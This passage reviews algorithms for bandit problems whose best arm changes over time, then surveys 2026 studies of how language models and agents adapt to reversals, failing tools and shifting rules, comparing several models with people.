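GLR-klUCB and diminishing exploration don't require the number of changes as an input, but their bounds get worse when shifts are small. Auer, Gajane and Ortner removed this weakness in 2019 with the AdSwitch algorithm. Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, credit that line of work with the first optimal √T rate for an unknown number of changes.

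AdSwitch eliminates an arm once the data show that it is inferior, then occasionally checks it again. According to Besson and colleagues, for each check it picks a possible shift size δ at random and plays the arm about 1/δ² times in a row to see whether a shift of that size has occurred. It checks for larger shifts more often, with a probability proportional to δ. The overall rate of checks also rises with the number of changes detected so far.

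A rough calculation that ignores logarithmic factors shows why this works for every δ. Suppose that in each round the learner begins a check for a change of size δ with probability δ√(Γ/(KT)).

- After a shift of size δ, the learner waits about √(KT/Γ)/δ rounds for such a check. It loses at most δ in each, so the wait costs about √(KT/Γ) whatever the size of the shift. Γ changes therefore cost about √(ΓKT).
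- Over the game, checks for size δ use about √(ΓT/K)/δ plays of each eliminated arm. An arm has to rise by at least its old gap to become the best, so the learner can skip checks for smaller shifts. Each play then loses at most δ, and the checks on all K arms cost about √(ΓKT).

No constant rate of forced exploration can balance the two losses for every shift size δ, because the learner collects rewards at the same pace whether the shift is large or small.

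According to Besson and colleagues, the guarantee requires a number of operations that grows as KT⁴, compared with KT for UCB. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 10¹⁶ operations instead of 20,000. They therefore tested a simplified version on short games, where GLR-klUCB greatly outperformed it.

Suk and Kpotufe improve the bound by counting fewer changes. Many breakpoints do no harm, for example when all the rewards fall but the same arm stays the best. Even a switch of the best arm may be too brief to matter. They call an arm unsafe if, over some interval of n rounds since the last significant shift, playing it throughout would have lost at least √(Kn). A significant shift occurs only when every arm has become unsafe. Suppose that in a problem with two arms, the second arm becomes better than the first by 0.1 per round, but for fewer than 200 rounds. The first arm is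 still safe, because the loss from playing it, 0.1n, does not reach √(2n) until n = 200.

Their algorithm, META, also eliminates arms, but it tests for differences between arms instead of changes in any one arm's mean. It schedules replays at random, in lengths of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. During a replay, all arms are available again, so the learner can compare the eliminated ones with the others. Short replays are frequent and detect large differences. Detecting small differences takes longer replays, which are rarer. META restarts from scratch when it has eliminated every arm.

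If S is the number of significant shifts, META's regret is at most of order √((S + 1)KT), up to logarithmic factors. S is at most the number of times the best arm switches, which is at most Γ. META also achieves regret of order √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) when the total variation V is limited, and it does not need V as an input.

The logarithmic factors are large in practice. The main theorem has a factor of ln³T, which is about 2,600 for a million rounds and exceeds √T. Suk and Kpotufe note that a different threshold reduces the factor to ln K·(ln KT)^(3/2), or about 38 for two arms.

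*Diminishing Exploration* describes a simpler way to ignore harmless changes. After an alarm, the learner compares recent rewards from the arms and skips the reset if the arm it previously favoured still looks best. The bound then also depends on the number of times the best arm changes, not on the total number of changes, but the designer must know the smallest gap between arms.

MASTER, which Wei and Luo proposed in 2021, runs several copies of a bandit algorithm on different time scales and also works without being given Γ. Huang and colleagues cite a later finding that MASTER's test for changes cannot trigger in realistic games shorter than 143 billion rounds.

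### Missed changes, false alarms and short segments

The proofs for detect-and-restart algorithms usually require the learner to detect every change, so each segment between changes must be long enough to provide the data for detection. For M-UCB with two arms, a million rounds, one breakpoint and a shift of 0.5, the recommended settings give a window size of w = 1,354 and forced exploration in about 2 per cent of rounds. With these settings, the theorem requires segments of at least 138,000 rounds. The guarantee from Huang and colleagues requires segments of order √(T ln T), where T is the total number of rounds, which limits the number of changes to about √(T/ln T). Neither guarantee covers two changes in quick succession.

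A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. For CUSUM, the delay grows in proportion to the threshold h, while the expected number of false alarms falls exponentially. A moderate increase in h therefore prevents most false alarms while adding little delay. A false alarm makes the learner discard good data and explore again. Missing a change is worse if the shift is large, because the learner keeps its outdated averages and recovers no faster than the plain bandit algorithm would.

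Huang and colleagues measured these errors in simulations with five arms, 100,000 rounds and 2,000 runs. Changes came at random times, with shifts between 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows average regret for three average intervals between changes.

| | 32 rounds | 1,004 rounds | 10,197 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, no detector | 17,044 | 12,635 | 7,563 |
| klUCB, no detector | 19,556 | 14,626 | 8,541 |
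| M-UCB's detector with klUCB | 23,635 | 7,890 | 3,513 |
| GLR-klUCB | 13,334 | 3,682 | 976 |
| Modular procedure, GLR test and klUCB | 13,247 | 3,671 | 972 |

When changes were about 10,000 rounds apart, runs averaged 9.6 changes, and the modular procedure raised 8.5 alarms per run, 7.7 of them correct. When changes were 32 rounds apart, it raised only 176 alarms for about 3,160 changes, but its regret was still lower than without a detector. In the two settings with longer segments, when the procedure missed a change, it typically missed about two in a row before the next alarm, but the proof allows for a learner that never recovers after a miss.

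M-UCB's detector did worse than no detector when changes came every 32 rounds. M-UCB's rate of forced exploration depends on the number of changes, so it explored heavily even though most segments between changes were too short for its test.

Forced exploration mattered much less in these simulations than in the worst case. In the first cycle, the modular procedure forced a play of each arm only about once every 4,200 rounds, so most of the detector's data must have come from the bandit algorithm's own choices. Huang and colleagues also compared the procedure with a version that had no forced exploration, in games of ten million rounds with about 126 changes. Average regret was 20,729 with forced exploration and 22,260 without it, and both versions detected about 121 changes. Huang and colleagues conclude that forced exploration is beneficial in long games, but with 20 runs per version, the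 difference could be due to chance. The changes also came at random times rather than when an adversary would choose.

### Changes that show without exploration

A learner needs little forced exploration if every important change affects the arm it is already playing, as happens in rotting bandits or when all arms change together.

*Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) studies a control problem with the same property. In each round, a controller chooses an input to keep a machine's output close to zero. The output depends on recent inputs and outputs, through unknown coefficients, and on a random disturbance. Once the controller has learned the coefficients, it can cancel everything except the disturbance, so the average squared output equals the disturbance's variance, σ².

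If the coefficients change, the old control rule no longer cancels the predictable part and the output power rises. The algorithm averages squared outputs over a window and raises an alarm when the average exceeds σ² + Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest increase it has to detect. It explores only at the start and after each alarm, each time for a period that grows as ln T. Its regret is the sum of the squared predictable outputs it failed to cancel. With C changes, the regret is of order (C + 1) ln T with high probability.

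The guarantee assumes that the designer knows σ² and Δ, that changes are far enough apart, and that every change raises the output power by at least Δ under the old control rule. Knowing σ² gives the controller information that a bandit learner lacks. If a bandit learner knew that the best arm always gives 1, it could tell from a single reward of 1/2 that it should try another arm.

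## Language models in tasks where the best option switches

Unlike a bandit algorithm, a language model has no explicit rule for revising its estimates. Its prompt usually contains the instructions and a record of its earlier choices and their rewards, and it replies with its next choice. The model's weights stay fixed during the task, so it can adapt only through the text in its prompt. Researchers have to infer from its choices how it uses old and new rewards.

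### Three models in a reversal task

Psychologists test flexibility with reversal learning, in which the better of two options becomes the worse one without warning. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave such a task to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*.

In each of 250 trials, the model chose between two planets, E and V, and won or lost 100 gold coins. The task had three hidden states. In one, E won with probability 0.8 and V with probability 0.2. In another, these probabilities were swapped, and in the third, both planets won half the time. The state changed by the following rules:

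- Every state has a target, which is the better planet. In the tied state, it is the planet that was worse in the last untied state.
- A state ends once the model has picked the target in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials if that doesn't happen.
- In the fixed order, the state that favours E leads to the tie, then to the state that favours V, then back to E. In the random order, the next state is either of the other two with equal probability.

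Each model completed 200 runs in each order. The prompt included a warning that the better planet might change several times and a list of every earlier choice and outcome. It allowed only a one-letter reply.

| | Order | Shifts after a loss | Trials spent on the old favourite after a switch | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
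| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| Human reference | – | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

All three models repeated their choice after more than 93 per cent of wins. They differed from people mainly in how they responded to losses, and DeepSeek-V3.2 persisted by far the longest. After a reversal, the old favourite loses in four out of five trials. A learner that switches after 3.5 per cent of losses and never after a win would stay with it for about 36 trials on average. It would stay for about five trials at the rates of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2, and for two or three at the human rate. The averages for DeepSeek-V3.2 exceed 16 trials, the longest a state can last, because the count continues into later states until the model first picks the other planet.

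### High reward with slow switching

Total wins are a poor guide to how quickly a learner switches. In the random order, Gemini-3-Flash won almost as often as the human reference, although it stayed with the previously best option more than three times as long. Its expected loss in the 20 trials after a switch was slightly lower, at 317 coins against 354 for the human reference.

One reason is that fast switching also makes a learner leave the better planet. People left an option after about half of their losses. Even the better planet loses one trial in five, so a learner that does the same abandons it about once every ten trials. A fast learner also has little time to benefit, because the state ends soon after the learner settles on the target.

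The range of possible scores is narrow, too. A learner that chose at random would win 125 trials on average in either order, and one that always knew the better planet would win roughly 160 to 175. GPT-5.2 in the fixed order therefore did slightly worse than chance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse. The study counts each wrong choice as a loss of 60 coins. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 812 coins after the average switch in the fixed order, equivalent to about 13.5 wrong choices in at most 16 trials. It probably reacted so late that the task had often switched back by the time it moved to the new favourite.

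All three models persisted longer in the random order, yet they won more and lost less after a switch. Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that unpredictable changes made the models commit more firmly. Part of the effect may come from how they measure persistence. In the fixed order, the two planets take turns as the better one, but in a quarter of cases in the random order, the same planet is better again after a tie. Staying with it is then correct, but the paper still counts it as perseveration.

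### Three possible sources of rigidity

To look for causes, the researchers fitted learning models to the choices. Each planet has a value Q, which starts at 0. The value of the chosen planet follows the same constant-step-size rule as the forgetful version of epsilon-greedy, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The step size is η₊ after a win and η₋ after a loss. The probability of choosing E is

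1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_E − Q_V))).

If β is large, the learner almost always picks the planet with the higher value. An extended version also updates the planet that the learner didn't choose, as if it had produced the opposite outcome. For that update, it multiplies the step size by κ, a number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average estimates for the extended version, with the fixed order for the language models.

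| | η₊ | η₋ | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.37 | 0.14 | 4.7 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 3.3 | 0.88 |
| Human reference | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.40 |

*Weak learning from losses* fits DeepSeek-V3.2 best. If a planet's value is 0.9, one loss lowers it to 0.87 with the step size fitted to DeepSeek-V3.2, and to about −0.05 with the step size fitted to humans. With DeepSeek-V3.2's step size, the value would reach 0 after 38 losses in a row, compared with five for Gemini-3-Flash and eight for GPT-5.2.

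*Near-deterministic choice* is most pronounced in Gemini-3-Flash. When one planet's value is 0.5 higher than the other's, the model's fitted β implies that it picks the higher-valued planet 91 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent under the human β. A learner that rarely picks the lower-valued option will rarely find out if that option has improved.

The third source is *suppression of the alternative*, which high values of κ suggest for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. Every win lowers the value of the other planet, even though the learner hasn't tried it. A high κ doesn't slow switching by itself, because losses raise that value by the same mechanism. But in the fit for GPT-5.2, a win moves the value 23 per cent of the way to −1, while a loss moves it only 7 per cent of the way to +1.

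The researchers treat these parameters as descriptions of behaviour, not as measurements of a process inside the models. The estimates depend on what the fitted model includes. For Gemini-3-Flash in the fixed order, β is 7.4 without κ and 4.7 with it, so κ can account for some of the apparent determinism. Neither version includes a tendency to repeat the last choice, which could produce similar data. *Experience Rot* (2026), a study of agents that reuse past experience, cites evidence that language models imitate their own earlier responses in long exchanges. In the reversal task, every prompt contained the model's own earlier choices.

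The same researchers had found low learning rates and near-deterministic choice in tasks without any change (*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, 2026), so the rigidity is not only a response to reversals.

### Does reasoning help?

The models could not reason in writing because their replies were limited to one letter. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) examined how language models update probabilities in a guessing game and a simulated protein experiment. Without reasoning, the models violated Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. Built-in reasoning eliminated most of the deviation from the rule.

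The evidence from bandit tasks is more mixed. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with 31 people on a task with four arms whose mean rewards drifted gradually over 300 rounds. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, plus the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning lowered regret, in some conditions to human levels, but the models still explored uncertain arms less effectively than people did. All six models are now old, and gradual drift is a different problem from an abrupt reversal.

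### A model trained on human choices

Centaur is Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. Its training data included a reversal task, so it might switch as people do. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a single reversal. One option paid out with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2 for 50 trials, then the probabilities swapped. They ran the task with 32 random seeds and gave Centaur only its own earlier choices and rewards.

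On average, Centaur reversed its choices only weakly, and its behaviour varied greatly between runs. With some seeds, it settled on the first option after a few trials and never left it. With others, it picked that option between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, as if at random. Namazova and colleagues don't report how many runs fell into each group. The original Llama-3.1-70B reversed more clearly. The researchers used a simulated learner with a constant step size of 0.5 as their standard of comparison, so the test doesn't directly measure how far Centaur's behaviour is from people's.

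Centaur nevertheless predicted the simulated learner's next choice better than Llama-3.1-70B did. Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a rule that usually repeats the previous choice. The rule predicts most choices of a learner that switches once, failing mainly around the switch, but it doesn't respond to the reversal at all when it generates the choices itself. More generally, as Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *mini-psych-agent*, a model in a prediction test receives the participant's real history before every trial, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes.

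*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026), a newer test, also found that a model that has learned to predict people's choices can adapt poorly to change. It compared small models that return a single choice without written reasoning. When the rewards changed over time, Minitaur-8B, which also learned from human choices, chose the better of two options in 49.0 per cent of trials, which is close to chance. Decision-2.0-Nox-4B did so in 69.0 per cent, Intern-Decision-4B in 65.6 per cent and Jev in 63.9 per cent.

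In a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning, Minitaur-8B was the best of seven open models at predicting human choices. Nox predicted them worse than uniform guessing, but it chose correctly most often when making its own choices, at 32.1 per cent against 25 per cent by chance. The ranking by correct choices depends on how the experimenter turns a model's probabilities into choices. When every model took its most probable option, Minitaur-8B came first with 34.3 per cent.

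### When a reliable tool stops working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave language model agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, of which only one group worked at any time. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye continued each run in three versions, in which B kept working, A worked again, or C worked for the first time. Ye split the runs again after turn 65. The tool descriptions never changed, but a call to the wrong group returned a failure message, and the agent kept its full history.

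The table shows the share of turns in which the agent completed its task, with 16 runs per model.

| | B keeps working after turn 40 | A works again after turn 40 | C first works after turn 40 | A works again after turn 40, then C after turn 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 44% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 23% |
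| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 69% |

A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one tool from the working group, called any required support tools, and avoided forbidden actions. The agent could also call groups that failed, and GPT-5.5 often did. When group C first worked after turn 40, GPT-5.5 completed 87 per cent of the turns, but only a quarter of its calls went to C. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to commit to one group early in a run and keep it, so its results were very good when that group worked and very poor otherwise.

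An agent that keeps using the old tool alongside the new one wastes calls but can still do its job. If it never tries the new tool, it fails every time, like a bandit algorithm that never plays the improved arm.

Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. He scored adaptation by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each switch. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. Scores changed little for MiMo-v2.5, from 0.13 to 0.15, and for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, from 0.25 to 0.32. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could therefore use the failure messages to switch, but they didn't do so reliably without an instruction.

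### Rules that reverse

In the tool test, a single successful call reveals which group works. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem. In each episode, the agent handles a series of cases from a field such as finance or health care and picks one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determines the best action from a few of the numbers that describe the case. The agent can invent test cases and ask how well each action would do. At some point, the rule changes without notice. One relevant number stops mattering and another takes its place. A third keeps its importance but reverses its effect, so that a high value that used to favour a stronger action now favours a weaker one, or vice versa.

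The benchmark has 256 episodes. The accuracy score in the next table is 0 for random choice and 100 for perfect choice. The last column measures how well the agent's descriptions of the rule before and after the change identify what changed.

| | Accuracy score | Old test cases repeated after the change | Change identified (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 10.3 | 63.7 |
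| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 7.0 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 16.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 0.2 | 6.3 |

Six of the eight models scored clearly above chance before the change. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points immediately after it and were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level in the last two batches of cases. In 36.3 per cent of the episodes that the researchers could assess, the agent described the rule the same way before and after the change. The figure was 65.6 per cent for GPT-6 Luna and 54.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B.

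Across the eight models, agents missed reversed effects more often than replaced factors. In 17.7 per cent of episodes, they identified the replacement in full but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4.1 per cent. One interpretation is that an agent rechecks which factors matter but keeps its old view of how they matter. The scoring allows another explanation, which Wang, Lai and colleagues also mention. To get credit for a reversal, an agent must know the direction of the effect both before and after the change, so an agent that never learned the original direction would be scored as missing the reversal even if it wasn't holding on to an old belief.

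Repeating an old test case is a good way to notice a change, because any difference in the answer must come from a change in the rule. Among runs of the same model, those with more repeated test cases tended to identify the change better. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most test cases and still did worse than Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Sol. When the researchers required every agent to run a minimum number of tests, the average accuracy score fell by 2.0 points. Forced exploration gives a bandit algorithm's change detector the data it needs, but these agents also had to choose informative tests and interpret the results.

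### A different meaning of belief inertia

Some researchers use "belief inertia" to mean that an agent receives a clear observation and doesn't act on it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. For example, an agent may read that there is a knife on the table and then conclude that it still has to find one.

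The researchers collected 100 such cases from agents they had trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. At three points in each case, they asked the agent a yes-or-no question about the disputed fact and compared the scores it gave to the two answers. Before its last action, the agent favoured neither answer. After the action, but before seeing the result, it strongly favoured the wrong one. Seeing the result changed the scores only slightly, and the agent still favoured the wrong answer. When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the prompt, the agents answered correctly and completed more of the tasks.

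This process differs from the one that Mendelson and Tadmor describe. A bandit algorithm's old belief is strong because many observations support it, whereas the mistaken belief in the household simulation is only one step old and comes from what the agent expected its action to do. All 100 cases are neglected observations, so they show what happens during this failure but not how common it is.

As a remedy, Wang, Leong and colleagues make the agent predict the result of its action, compare the prediction with what it observes, and write down a revised belief. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this raised the success rate on unfamiliar household tasks from 47.6 to 49.8 per cent for an agent that already reasoned before each action. The gains were larger when they trained small models to follow the procedure. On unfamiliar science tasks, the success rate of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 13.7 to 45.3 per cent.

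*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for the number of times an agent calls a tool command that is no longer valid. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 such calls per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. A persistent memory reduced these figures to 2.05 and 0.44, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76. Some of these calls may be unavoidable, since a failed call can be the agent's first sign of a change.

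An agent may also notice a change and still not adapt to it. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave agents computer tasks after altering something the usual solution relies on, such as permission to write to a folder. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent of runs, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1 per cent.

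The researchers also tested seven models with instructions that described the change. On average, the models recovered 71.7 per cent of the performance they had lost because of the change. This suggests that they had struggled both to work out what had changed and to find another solution. The environments differed from what the agent would normally expect but didn't change during the task, so the results concern assumptions from training rather than a record of earlier rewards.

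### What the experiments can tell apart

Several causes can make a language model keep choosing an option that is no longer the best. They predict different results in experiments designed to separate them:

| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't try the alternative | It switches promptly when it is shown the alternative's current reward |
| It gives losses too little weight | It responds to a win but not to an equally informative loss |
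| It ignores what it sees | It chooses well once its mistaken belief is corrected |
| Old rewards outweigh new ones | It takes longer to switch after a longer stable period |
| It copies its own earlier choices | It switches faster when the prompt doesn't attribute those choices to it |

The reversal study shows that missing data alone cannot explain DeepSeek-V3.2's behaviour, because the model was playing the option that had become worse and its prompt listed every loss. The model may have given losses little weight, but copying or a failure to use the list at all could also explain its choices.

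Asking the model what it believes adds information, but its answers may not match what drives its actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that when agents changed their preferred action, they rarely corrected their reported beliefs at the same time.

It is also unclear whether language models show belief inertia in Mendelson and Tadmor's sense. The clearest sign that a model is averaging past rewards would be slower recovery after a longer stable period, as with epsilon-greedy. The reversal study cannot test this well because its states last at most 16 trials, and neither can the Centaur test, because it always reversed the rewards after trial 50.

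In Ye's experiment, group C started to work after 40 turns in some runs and after 65 in others, which allows a rough comparison of the two waits. Completion was lower after the longer wait for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-5.5, but higher for MiMo-v2.5. The runs with the longer wait also contained an extra switch, so the length of the record may not be the cause of these differences.

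Another open question is whether a model relearns each reward separately or infers that the whole situation has changed. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task that can distinguish the two. People and language models learn the correct responses to several made-up words, and then all of these responses change together without notice. A learner that infers the switch from feedback on a few words can update its responses to the others before testing them, while one that stores each response separately has to relearn every word.
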